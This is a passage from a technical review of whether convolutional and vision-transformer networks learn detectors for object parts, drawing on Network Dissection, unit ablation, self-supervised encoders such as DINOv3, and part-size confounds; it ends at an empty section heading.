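| Part | 13 | 17 | 16 | 4 |
| Scene | 15 | 14 | 21 | 5 |
| Texture | 64 | 72 | 23 | 36 |
| Material | 2 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Colour | 44 | 19 | 12 | 1 |

The four part detectors that Network Dissection found respond to wheels, heads, seat cushions and crosswalks. A crosswalk is part of a road, but it is hardly an object part in the sense that a wheel or a leg is. The IoU threshold of 0.04 is only part of the reason for the low number. Without it, a part would be the best label for 14 of the 256 units, close to the 16 part units that people identified. The additions include hair, screens, shop windows and roofs.

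The corresponding number for the ImageNet network would show directly how much object training adds, but Zhou and colleagues show that network's part detectors only in charts. Their written results compare the total number of detectors and the number of object detectors. Network Dissection is therefore good evidence that part units are rare in a scene network, but it has no published number for how many more an object-trained network has. The best evidence for that comparison is still the workers' labels and the AP scores.

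Fine-tuning a scene network on objects can turn existing units into part detectors, though the evidence is individual examples rather than a count. When Zhou and colleagues continued training the scene AlexNet on ImageNet, some units that had detected other things came to detect dogs' ears and heads. When they fine-tuned in the opposite direction, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. They found that roughly half of the 256 layer-5 units kept their concept in each direction (139 from ImageNet to Places and 135 from Places to ImageNet).

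All these comparisons change the photographs along with the task, and the change in photographs alone might produce the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues measured effective receptive fields about 70 pixels across in the last convolutional layer of both networks. A region of that size contains a dog's head when the dog fills the photograph, but it may contain an entire lamp or chair in a photograph of a living room.

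If each unit simply learned a pattern that often appears in a region of this size, it would tend to become a part detector in the ImageNet network and an object detector in the scene network, even if both tasks needed parts equally. The 0.84 correlation is harder to explain this way because it involves differences between objects within one set of scene photographs.

### Part units in a deeper scene network

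Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a larger share of parts in a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 different object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Somewhat more than 22 units matched parts, because some parts, such as "head", were matched by several units.

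That is about two parts for every five objects, compared with four parts for 31 objects in the AlexNet. The extra depth and width of VGG-16 may explain the higher share of parts, but Bau and colleagues also changed the procedure. They used the strongest 1% of each unit's responses instead of 0.5%, and had a segmentation network, rather than people, outline the concepts. They also added the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object to the list of parts. A unit that responds to the upper half of a bed can therefore count as a part detector, although that region has no name and is not a semantic part in the usual sense.

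The figure of 22 thus probably overstates how many named parts the network detects. The segmentation network could also recognize 1,452 part labels but only 335 object classes, so units had far more chances to match a part than an object. They matched about 1.5% of the parts and about 15% of the objects.

The number of parts was highest two layers earlier, where units matched 25 parts and 28 object classes. Over the next two layers, the number of object classes nearly doubled while the number of parts fell slightly. One explanation is that the network detects some objects by first detecting their parts. Bau and colleagues did not trace which units feed into which, so this remains a guess.

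Training on photographs of scenes doesn't always lead to a shortage of part units. In the same study, Bau and colleagues examined a generative adversarial network, a type of network that learns to produce realistic images, trained on photographs of kitchens. In the layer that matched the most concepts, 41 units matched parts and only 19 matched whole objects. To draw an oven, a network must produce its door and controls, which it can do without if it only has to name the kitchen.

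The comparison is loose, because the generator has a different architecture and was trained on only one kind of room. It also runs in the opposite direction, from random numbers to an image, so its units help draw parts instead of detecting them.

### Removing units from the scene network

A unit that matches a concept may still contribute nothing to scene recognition. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to Network Dissection and predicts that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes.

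Bau and colleagues had already tested how much units matter in their VGG-16 by silencing them without retraining the network. For each kind of scene, they measured how well the network could distinguish it from all the others, on a test where guessing scores 50%. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered the score on training images, then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images.

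The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is what happened when Bau and colleagues removed units:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

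Without the 20 units most important for recognizing ski resorts, the network can barely tell these scenes from others, but its overall accuracy hardly changes. If only those 20 units are kept, the network recognizes ski resorts almost as well as before but can recognize little else. Results were similar for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

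Silencing a single unit can substantially lower a network's accuracy on a class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* silenced layer-5 units one at a time in AlexNets. For more than half of the units, this lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%, and the largest drop was 50%.

These results only partly answer the objection. Bau and colleagues selected units by how much harm removing them caused, then looked at their labels. They found that important units often detect objects that make sense for the scene, and that units important to many scenes match their concepts more closely. This doesn't show whether every unit labelled "airplane" matters, since several units could detect airplanes and compensate when one is removed.

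At least one part unit, a detector for people's heads, does seem to matter to the network, although a head may be useful mainly as a sign that a person is present. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Among the four units most important for recognizing bedrooms, the detectors for beds, sofas and heads responded more strongly after the changes.

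Bau and colleagues did not remove all the part units together. Comparing the loss from doing so with the loss from removing an equal number of object units would give us a much better idea of how much scene recognition depends on parts.

### Whether part units in scene networks contradict the hypothesis

The part units in scene networks may be consistent with the task-demand hypothesis. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues proposed that networks learn parts "to the degree" they need them, and a scene network may need some parts indirectly. Wheels help to detect cars, and cars help to recognize a street. In the AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, the part unit with the highest IoU is a wheel detector, and the same layer has units for cars, buses and trains. Part units in scene networks would contradict the hypothesis if it meant that a network learns only the immediate components of what it has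 to name, but so would the dog units in networks trained to name dogs.

The part units therefore narrow the hypothesis more than they contradict it. A task can lead a network to learn part detectors even when its labels are two levels above parts, so we can't predict from the labels alone that a network will have none. The small number of part units in AlexNet is consistent with the task needing parts only weakly and indirectly. The larger share in VGG-16 is harder to interpret, because some of its "parts" are halves of objects.

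Indirect need also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any part could help detect an object that helps identify some scene. A clear result against the hypothesis would be a scene network that has many part units but loses no accuracy when all of them are removed at once. Another would be a scene network with as many part detectors as an object network trained on the same photographs.

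## Part representations in networks trained without labels

Most of the networks compared so far were trained on object labels, bounding boxes or scene labels provided by humans. Self-supervised networks are instead trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the colours of a grey photograph. If a network learns parts to the degree that its training task requires them, the parts found in a self-supervised network should depend on which task it was trained on.

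### Colouring, jigsaws and sound

In 2017, Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 12 self-supervised networks, nearly all of them AlexNets. Some were trained on still images, for example to fill in a missing region, and others on video, for example to put frames in the right order. In layer 5, these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and none had as many different detectors as the AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of scene.

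The detectors a network learned depended on its training task. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. A network trained to reassemble the shuffled pieces of a picture had some part and object detectors, as did one trained to predict a video's background sound from a single frame. Zhou and colleagues inferred that "emergent units represent concepts required to solve a primary task". Fitting pieces together may require knowing how the parts of an object line up, and predicting sound may require recognizing people and cars. They thought textures might be enough for colouring.

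This is the task-demand hypothesis again, but the colour result is weak evidence for it. The colouring network had to predict colour, but it received only grey images, so its units could not respond to colour directly, whatever the task required. Zhou and colleagues also found detectors for people's heads in this network. Heads might help with colouring because skin and hair have typical colours, but this is another explanation after the fact.

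The scarcity of object detectors in self-supervised networks is also hard to interpret. The self-supervised networks of that time were generally worse than label-trained ones, and linear classifiers built on their features recognized objects and scenes much less accurately. Scoring units one at a time also puts them at a disadvantage, because they gained more than label-trained networks when Fong and Vedaldi combined filters.

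### Vision transformers and two ways to train them

Later self-supervised networks are much stronger, and most are vision transformers. A common version, ViT-B, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and the weights depend on the tokens' content. An additional class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, collects information about the whole image.

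A token in a vision transformer can use information from the entire image from the first block onwards, unlike an early convolutional filter, so the features at a dog's ear may include information about its tail.

There are two main ways to train such a network without labels. In contrastive learning, the training procedure takes random crops V₁, V₂ and so on from one photograph and alters their colours or blurs them. The encoder E, which is the network we want to train, computes features for each crop, and a small additional network P, the projector, transforms these features. The loss is

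loss = Σ_i Σ_j ℓ(P(E(V_i)), P(E(V_j)))

where ℓ is small when the two outputs agree. A network could minimize this loss by giving the same output for every photograph. Some methods prevent this by penalizing agreement between different photographs, and others have different safeguards. I use "contrastive" for both kinds.

In masked image modelling, the procedure hides some patches, and the network predicts them from the visible ones. In simplified form, the loss is

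loss = ℓ(D(E(visible patches)), T(hidden patches))

Here D is a decoder and T is the target it has to predict. The target is colour values in a method called MAE, and codes from a separate network in one called BEiT. A third method, CAE, adds a second term:

ℓ(R(E(visible patches)), E(hidden patches))

One term of the context autoencoder's (CAE's) training loss trains a module R to predict the features that the encoder would compute for the hidden patches. CAE therefore has to predict a description of what is hidden as well as its appearance.

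### Parts and wholes in the training task

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning*, argue that both methods encourage a network to learn about parts. Suppose contrastive learning uses two crops of a photograph, one showing a dog's head and the other its hind legs. The encoder's features for the two crops should differ, but the projector's outputs have to be similar. Zhu and colleagues propose that the projector maps each part to a representation of the whole dog. They therefore call contrastive learning a part-to-whole task, and they assume that it works better if the encoder describes each part in detail.

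Some researchers describe masked image modelling as a part-to-part task. If an animal's head is visible and its legs are hidden, the network has to predict the legs from the head.

This argument is more specific than the 2016 study about the training task's need for parts, but it may also apply to training with labels. In MoCo v3, one of the contrastive methods tested, a crop covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph. The label-trained network, DeiT, used the same range, so it often had to name a dog from its head alone, which is also a part-to-whole task.

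The difference may depend on where the network combines parts into a representation of the whole object. A contrastive network can do this in the projector, which comes after the encoder. In DeiT, only a linear classifier follows the encoder, so most of this has to happen inside the encoder. If this is right, a contrastive encoder may preserve more information about parts even if contrastive learning doesn't need them more than classification does.

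### Seven encoders of the same size

Zhu and colleagues compared seven published ViT-B encoders, all kept frozen: DeiT; the contrastive models MoCo v3 and DINO; the masked-image models BEiT, MAE and CAE; and iBOT, which combines both approaches.

Their most direct test of part information was retrieval. They cut square patches from photographs of birds, each centred on the right eye, right leg, left wing or tail, and enlarged each patch to the encoder's full input size, so the encoder could not use information from outside the patch. For each patch, they ranked all the others by feature similarity and computed the average precision for finding patches of the same part. They did the same for people's noses, right wrists and left ankles. In a separate test, they trained a linear classifier to identify the part.

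| Encoder | Training | Retrieval AP, bird parts | Retrieval AP, human parts | Linear accuracy, bird parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Labels | 35.0 | 44.1 | 90.9% |
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive | 50.8 | 52.3 | 93.8% |
| DINO | Contrastive | 48.9 | 51.8 | 93.2% |
| BEiT | Masked images | 27.9 | 35.3 | 55.4% |
| MAE | Masked images | 28.5 | 37.1 | 86.9% |
| CAE | Masked images | 58.0 | 57.0 | 89.5% |
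| iBOT | Both | 49.3 | 59.2 | 93.8% |

CAE, iBOT and the two contrastive encoders all clearly beat DeiT in retrieval. Zhu and colleagues describe iBOT as the best, but CAE scores almost nine points higher on bird parts.

BEiT and MAE do worse than DeiT. If the four bird parts were about equally common, a random ranking would have an AP of about 25, so these two encoders hardly group patches by part. This is a problem for the part-to-part argument, because both were trained to predict hidden regions from visible ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prediction target matters. The patches that MAE represents similarly tend to share colours, as one might expect of a network trained to predict colour values. CAE's additional term, which uses the encoder's own features, may help it with parts.

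The classifier results suggest that most of the encoders contain plenty of information about parts. DeiT's retrieval AP is 15.8 points below MoCo v3's, but its linear accuracy is only 2.9 points lower. MAE is close to chance in retrieval, yet a linear classifier trained on its features identifies the correct part in 86.9% of patches. Retrieval depends on which differences between patches dominate the features. DeiT's features for two eyes from different species may differ considerably even if they also indicate that both are eyes.

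MAE came first in another test, which used a single linear layer trained on each frozen encoder to locate the joints and facial points of people in COCO photographs. Its AP was 23.6, compared with 17.5 for CAE, 16.6 for DINO and 6.8 for DeiT. Zhu and colleagues, who ran the test, had expected MAE to do well because they think locating these points relies on less abstract features. So MAE's features work poorly for matching one person's ankle with another's, but well for locating an ankle.

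### Small differences in segmentation

Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear layer to label every pixel with an object class or a part class. The scores are the mean IoU over all classes, from 0 to 100.

On the usual 150 classes of ADE20K, which include surfaces such as walls, DeiT scored 34.9 and DINO 34.5. On 209 part classes from the same dataset, the order reversed, with 27.3 for DeiT and 28.9 for DINO. For a closer comparison, they restricted the object classes to the ones that the parts belong to:

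| Encoder | ADE20K, 59 objects | ADE20K, 209 parts | PASCAL, 16 objects | PASCAL, 193 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 52.6 | 27.3 | 92.2 | 27.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 50.2 | 27.1 | 89.4 | 27.1 |
| DINO | 50.8 | 28.9 | 88.0 | 27.8 |
| BEiT | 28.6 | 18.6 | 56.4 | 14.8 |
| MAE | 41.0 | 26.3 | 76.1 | 24.3 |
| CAE | 47.4 | 28.4 | 83.3 | 27.8 |
| iBOT | 55.2 | 32.2 | 92.1 | 30.7 |

DeiT's advantage over CAE and MAE on objects mostly disappears on parts. CAE scores 8.9 points below DeiT on PASCAL objects but 0.4 points above it on PASCAL parts. MAE scores 11.6 points below DeiT on ADE20K objects but only 1.0 point below it on ADE20K parts. Part scores are lower overall, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller gaps, because MAE reaches 78% of DeiT's score on objects and 96% on parts.

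The differences in part scores are mostly too small to be convincing. DINO leads DeiT by only 0.4 points on PASCAL parts, while on a third dataset, of people's body parts and clothing, changing the linear layer's learning rate within a reasonable range moved some encoders' scores by 0.6 points. MoCo v3, which did very well in retrieval, is slightly behind DeiT on both sets of parts. Only iBOT clearly leads DeiT on both, but it also beats DeiT on ADE20K objects, so it may just be a better encoder overall.

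The gaps may be smaller partly because most of the part classes also specify the object. To label a pixel correctly, the network has to distinguish a cat's leg from a dog's, and training on object labels helps with that. The retrieval test measures only whether two patches show the same part, so knowing the species doesn't help and may hurt performance.

The photographs used for training may also matter. Zhu and colleagues tested a variant of MAE that was trained on COCO's everyday photographs and could process longer sequences of patches. It scored 45.9 on the dataset of body parts and clothing, higher than any encoder in the main comparison, while the original MAE scored 38.2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that crops from crowded photographs contain parts of more objects. The longer sequences could also have contributed.

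### From the encoder to the projector

The most informative comparison is within single networks. Zhu and colleagues repeated the retrieval tests on the output of the projector, which is normally discarded after training. They also tested whole-object retrieval on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten categories.

| Network | Bird parts, encoder | Bird parts, projector | Whole objects, encoder | Whole objects, projector |
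|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 50.8 | 28.4 | 40.6 | 56.0 |
| DINO | 48.9 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 61.5 |
| iBOT | 49.3 | 31.2 | 40.2 | 60.0 |
| DeiT | 35.0 | no projector | 71.3 | no projector |

In all three networks, the projector makes parts much harder to retrieve and objects much easier. The retrieval tests on COCO gave the same pattern. This is good evidence for the part-to-whole account, because each comparison uses the same photographs, training task and starting weights. Part identity clearly has less influence on similarity after the projector, but this doesn't show that the part information is removed, since a classifier might still recover it.

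In a contrastive network, the loss acts directly on the projector's output. In DeiT, only the linear classifier separates the encoder's output from the loss, so DeiT's encoder output is better compared with the contrastive networks' projected features. In that comparison, DeiT scores 35.0 on bird parts, slightly higher than the contrastive networks' 28.4 to 31.7. DeiT's lower score in the first table may be due mainly to where in the networks Zhu and colleagues took the features.

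How easily parts can be retrieved therefore depends on a layer's distance from the loss as well as on the task. AlexNet's layer 5, which had the highest part scores in the 2016 study, also has three fully connected layers between it and the loss. Distance alone isn't enough, though, since MAE's encoder does badly at part retrieval even with a decoder between it and the loss.

One could separate the two effects by training a classifier with a projector between the encoder and the final linear layer, then testing whether the encoder represents parts. Zhu and colleagues worked with published encoders and did not try this. A simpler check is to test the earlier layers of a network trained with labels.

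### The best layer of each network

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) examined every layer of six ViT-B networks. Two were trained contrastively (DINO and MoCo v3), two on masked images (MAE and BEiT), one on ImageNet labels, and one (CLIP) to match photographs with their captions.

In one experiment, they averaged each network's features over regions that people had outlined as parts, and grouped the averages into clusters without using the part names. They then measured purity, the share of regions that belong to the most common part in their cluster:

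purity = (1/N) Σ_k (size of the largest part class in cluster k)

where N is the number of regions. The label-trained network had the highest purity for parts. The contrastive networks were close behind and ahead of CLIP. MAE and BEiT came last, but by less than on whole objects, where both the label-trained network and CLIP had a large lead. So contrastive training again did relatively better on parts than on objects, but this time it did not overtake training with labels.

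The different result may have several causes. Walmer and colleagues' label-trained network had first been trained on about 21,000 ImageNet categories, and then on 1,000. They also gave the networks whole photographs, so the features for a region could reflect the rest of the object. If the part labels distinguish a bird's head from a fish's, features that identify the animal make the clusters purer.

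Their point-matching test is a better check on the effect of depth. In SPair-71k, each pair of photographs shows two objects of the same category, with matching points marked on both. The network receives a point in one photograph, such as the tip of an ear, and must find the matching point in the other by comparing features. The table gives the percentage of points found within the allowed distance of the marked location, using the best of each network's 12 layers.

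| Network | Points found | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30.7% | 8 |
| Label-trained | 28.6% | 9 |
| DINO | 28.3% | 9 |
| MoCo v3 | 25.9% | 9 |
| BEiT | 24.1% | 8 |
| MAE | 22.7% | 11 |

When each network is tested at its best layer, the contrastive networks no longer have an advantage. The label-trained network does about as well as DINO, and CLIP does better than both. No network's last layer is its best for parts, although the last layer is best for recognizing whole images in every network except BEiT. This is consistent with the idea that features for wholes replace features for parts in the layers closest to the loss.

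Walmer and colleagues also found that attention in the label-trained network and CLIP stops following the objects about halfway through the layers. In later layers, it becomes sparse, with no apparent relation to the image. They suggest that the scene's layout has already been processed by this point and that the later layers compute the output. A comparison at the last layer would therefore underestimate how much these two networks represent about parts.

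### Larger models from 2025

The self-supervised model DINOv3, released in August 2025, combines a loss for the whole image with a loss for predicting the features of hidden patches. The paper *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two losses can conflict.

In Siméoni and colleagues' first version of the training, a linear classifier on the class token improved steadily at classifying ImageNet photographs over a million steps. A linear layer on the patch features, used to segment the objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, got worse after about 200,000 steps. In the largest model, with almost 7 billion weights, segmentation performance ended below its early level. The features of each patch became more similar to the class token and to the features of unrelated patches. The researchers conclude that the loss for the whole image increasingly dominated the training.

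To prevent this, they compared the network being trained with an earlier version of itself that had better patch features. An additional loss term kept the similarities between patches close to those in the earlier version:

loss = ‖X Xᵀ − Y Yᵀ‖²

The rows of X are the current network's patch features, each scaled to length 1, and the rows of Y are those of the earlier version. Each entry of X Xᵀ is the similarity between two patches. The features can change freely as long as these similarities stay the same. When Siméoni and colleagues added this term after a million steps, segmentation improved within 10,000 steps, while performance on whole-image tasks changed little.

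This is unusually clean evidence that the loss affects local features, because the photographs and architecture stayed the same and the network continued from its existing weights. However, the test used whole objects, so it isn't direct evidence about parts. The result also shows that one training task can produce quite different patch features depending on how long training lasts.

Siméoni and colleagues tested matching points on SPair photographs too. I have set these results beside the same models' accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier:

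| Model | Human supervision | ImageNet accuracy | Points matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Captions | 89.3% | 23.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | None | 88.4% | 58.7% |
| DINOv2 | None | 87.3% | 56.1% |
| Web-DINO | None | 85.9% | 32.2% |
| Franca | None | 84.8% | 51.0% |

The model that names objects best matches the fewest points between them, fewer than half as many as Franca, which is the worst at naming objects. Good object recognition evidently doesn't require features that match well between objects. The absence of labels doesn't explain the scores either, because Web-DINO, a version of DINOv2 enlarged to 7 billion weights, matches fewer points than SigLIP 2. The models also differ in size, training photographs and length of training, so we can't attribute the differences in their scores to the type of supervision alone.

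The choice of layer could also affect this comparison. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced PEcore, reports that the model's best general features are in its intermediate layers rather than at its output. The 23.1% figure may therefore greatly understate how well PEcore can match points. Walmer and colleagues found this for CLIP, which is trained similarly.

### Finding a part from one example

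In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3 directly on named parts. Their method, which involves no training for the task, receives one photograph with an outlined part, such as a dog's ear, and has to outline the same part in another photograph. It groups patches of the second photograph that have similar features into regions, finds the region that best matches the example, and adds other regions that resemble it.

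A method using DINOv3's features reached a mean IoU of 50.5 on 56 parts from PASCAL-Part and 38.7 on 303 parts from another dataset, PACO-Part. A rival method scored 44.5 and 36.3, although it also used SAM, a model trained on outlines of objects and regions. DINOv3's features are thus good enough to find many parts from a single example, even though DINOv3 was trained without part labels.

But some of the score is due to the method. When Cuttano and colleagues simply marked every patch that was similar enough to the example, the score on PASCAL-Part was 35.4. One difficulty was that an example of a person's head could produce a strong response over the whole person. The features at the head apparently represent the person as well as the head.

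They also found that DINOv3's features contain information about position in the image. A patch on the left of one photograph tends to match patches on the left of another, especially in plain areas, even if the content is unrelated. To correct for this, they ran the encoder on an image of random noise, found the main directions in which the resulting features varied, and removed these directions from the features of real photographs. This raised the score on PASCAL-Part by 2.7 points. On SPair, the share of points that the medium-sized DINOv3 matched within the most lenient distance threshold rose from 59.8% to 66.4%.

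If heads tend to be near the top of photographs, position can also help a network that has learned nothing about heads. Here, position mostly caused errors, so DINOv3's uncorrected scores probably understate how well it represents parts. Position affects DINOv2 much less. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that the loss term that preserves similarities between patches may have strengthened the effect in DINOv3.

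These results don't show whether training without labels produces better part representations. Cuttano and colleagues did not run their full method on an encoder trained with labels, and the competing methods differ from theirs in more than the encoder.

### Which patches belong to the same object

A network might recognize a handle and a mug without representing that the handle belongs to the mug. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this second kind of information with a probe. Given the features x and y of two patches, the probe estimates the probability that they lie on the same object:

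probability = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The probe learns the matrix W and the number b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Always answering "different" would be correct 72.6% of the time. The probe's best accuracy was 90.2% with the large version of DINOv2, 84.2% with a transformer trained with labels, 82.9% with CLIP and 76.3% with MAE.

Training with labels is thus enough for a network to learn a good deal about which patches belong together, though DINOv2 learns more. The best layer for this was 39% of the way through the label-trained network and 78% of the way through DINOv2. In a test image with several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers separated the cars and later layers increasingly grouped them together, so information about individual objects again gave way to information about categories.

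Li and colleagues then took the component of the features that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of each image. DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, which suggests that the information in this component helps with the training task. But shuffling almost any component would probably raise the loss somewhat, so it is hard to judge how much this information matters.

The probe's accuracy may also overstate how well these models represent whole objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe is much less likely to link two patches of the same object if they are far apart. The probability follows this curve closely:

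P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between the patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for neighbouring patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. Accuracy was 97.5% on objects covering two to four patches and 61.6% on those covering 64 or more. A model can therefore do well on this test partly because nearby patches usually belong to the same object.

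Distant patches of an object still tended somewhat to be linked, and Singal found that this was related more to their category than to the individual object. CLIP showed a similar pattern. The probe performed close to chance on MAE, though Singal tested only one layer and one probe for each of these models.

Singal also compared pairs of patches within an object with pairs in which one patch lay on a labelled part, such as the handle of a mug. The probe linked the patches equally often in both cases. Singal concludes that the model groups the part with its object instead of treating it as separate. But the probe was trained only to detect whether two patches belong to the same object, which encouraged it to ignore the boundary between a handle and a mug. The model may well represent that boundary in features that the probe doesn't use.

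### Which features other tasks use

People use the features of a trained self-supervised network for tasks it wasn't trained on, so researchers can compare which features different tasks use while keeping the network the same. *Into the Rabbit Hull* does this for DINOv2, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features.

Classification used features that respond everywhere in an image except on the object. Segmentation used features that respond to object boundaries, and depth estimation used three groups of features, each for a different visual cue to distance. The three tasks use different information from the same network, but none of the feature groups that stand out for any task represents semantic parts.

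DINOv2 has features for object parts. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) also applied a sparse autoencoder to the model and found separate features for rabbits' ears, face, body and paws among those most associated with the rabbit class. Neither study reports how much accuracy a classifier would lose without these features.

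## Why some parts are learned and others are not

According to the selection claim, the parts a network learns are the ones that help it with its task. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested this on the detection network by comparing how discriminative each part is with how well layer 5 detects it.

Discriminativeness (δ) is the average fall in the score for the correct class after silencing a filter or blacking out a part. For a filter, the average covers all images of one class, and for a part, it covers all images that contain the part.

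### The filters that matter most

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a filter as discriminative for a class if its δ exceeded twice the standard deviation of δ over all 256 filters in layer 5. On average, nine filters per class met this threshold. The 16 classes have 105 different discriminative filters in total, so they share few of them.

A threshold of this kind would pick out some filters in almost any network. If the δ values were normally distributed noise around zero, about six of the 256 filters would pass. Silencing the nine filters together gives better evidence that they matter, because it lowered the average class score by 48.6 points from 69.2. Silencing the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8. The comparison somewhat favours the nine, because the researchers selected them for their effect on the score, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

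People had already judged what each filter responds to, which makes it possible to compare the discriminative filters with the rest of the layer:

| What the filter responds to | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a piece of a part | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing consistent | 78% | 18% |

The columns add up to less than 100%, presumably because annotators could also answer "not sure".

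About four of the nine discriminative filters for a class therefore respond to one of its parts. This supports the selection claim, but around 18 filters respond to parts of any given class, and about 14 of them are not discriminative, meaning that silencing one alone has no large effect. This may be because several filters respond to the same part, so the others compensate when one is silenced. Even so, a part filter is about ten times as likely to be discriminative as any other filter (4 in 18 compared with 5 in 238).

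Where these filters respond depends on the object. For bicycles, the responses fall on the wheels, and for cats, mostly on parts of the head. For horses, they fall on the body and legs, with very few on the head. For cars, they are spread over the whole surface.

### Hiding parts of the object

Blacking out parts gave similar results. The wheel was the only discriminative part of a bicycle. The head mattered a great deal for cats, the wings for birds, and the torso for horses and cows. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses.

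Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues offer two explanations for these differences. A part may be more useful if it is usually visible. In PASCAL photographs, the wheels of buses are often hidden, and cats and dogs often appear in close-up, without their bodies. A part may also be more useful if it looks much the same on every object of the class. Horses have similar torsos, while dogs' torsos vary with breed and size. Both explanations are plausible, though the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

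A more basic problem is that δ depends on what the network has already learned. Suppose a network learned to detect wheels only because they are large and easy to detect. It could then use its wheel filters to recognize bicycles, so blacking out the wheels would lower the score. The wheels would be discriminative because the network had learned them, not the other way round. The study of scene networks avoided this problem by using annotations to measure how informative each object was, but there is no such measure here for object parts.

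The black mask leaves the part's outline visible, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out. A blacked-out wheel is still a round shape in the right place, so masking could make a part seem less useful than it is.

Masks can also lower a score without hiding anything useful. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's predictions soon changed, even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Many of the new predictions were classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which suggests that the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content.

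This effect may be weaker for blacked-out parts, because the detection network has no class for crossword puzzles and one solid mask differs from scattered squares. But the effect probably grows with the size of the mask. Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they can run without the tokens for the hidden region. When Jain and colleagues left those tokens out of a transformer's input, its prediction usually stayed the same, even with large regions missing.

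### How much of the pattern is due to size

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 across parts between discriminativeness and AP in layer 5, and concluded that useful parts emerge much more than others. However, the size of a part relative to its object correlated with both discriminativeness (0.87) and AP (0.7).

Part size alone could make discriminativeness and AP rise together. Blacking out a horse's torso hides most of the horse and would lower the score of almost any recognition system, while blacking out an ear hides only a few pixels. The AP test also favours large parts.

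A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related when a third is held fixed. For discriminativeness and AP, with size held fixed, it is

(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.12

This value is calculated from the published figures, and the study itself does not report it. The calculation assumes that all three correlations cover the same parts and use the same measure of size. Because the figures are rounded, the value could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.24. Chance variation among only 105 parts adds a standard error of about 0.1. Among parts of equal size, then, the more discriminative ones have at most slightly higher AP scores, and may have no advantage.

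The same calculation for size and AP, with discriminativeness held fixed, gives about 0.36, though rounding means the value could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.50. Size therefore predicts AP somewhat better than discriminativeness does, even after accounting for the overlap between them.

Usefulness may still matter. A large part may be more useful because it is large, for example because some of it stays visible when another object stands in front. Holding size fixed removes any such real advantage along with the artefact of the mask. To separate the two, one could black out a region of the same area elsewhere on the object and subtract the resulting fall in score from the fall caused by masking the part. Zeiler and Fergus used random masks as a control in a small test with dogs, but the published δ values for parts are not corrected this way.

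Size may also affect what a network learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on images that each contained a circle and a square, and varied the relative size of the two shapes. The colour of each shape gave some information about the correct label.

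When both colours were equally reliable, the network relied more heavily on the larger shape than the best possible classifier would. When one shape was four times the size of the other, the network favoured the larger shape even if its colour was less reliable. In simpler experiments with artificial data, linear models had almost no such bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

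The experiment used coloured circles and squares, which are very different from heads and ears, and it measured the network's answers rather than its filters. But the researchers controlled the sizes, so the result shows that size can cause a network to rely on a feature. The correlation between a part's size and its AP may therefore be partly a real effect of learning. In that case, the selection claim is too simple, because a network would learn a cow's torso before its ears even if the ears were a better guide to the species.

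### Small parts with high scores

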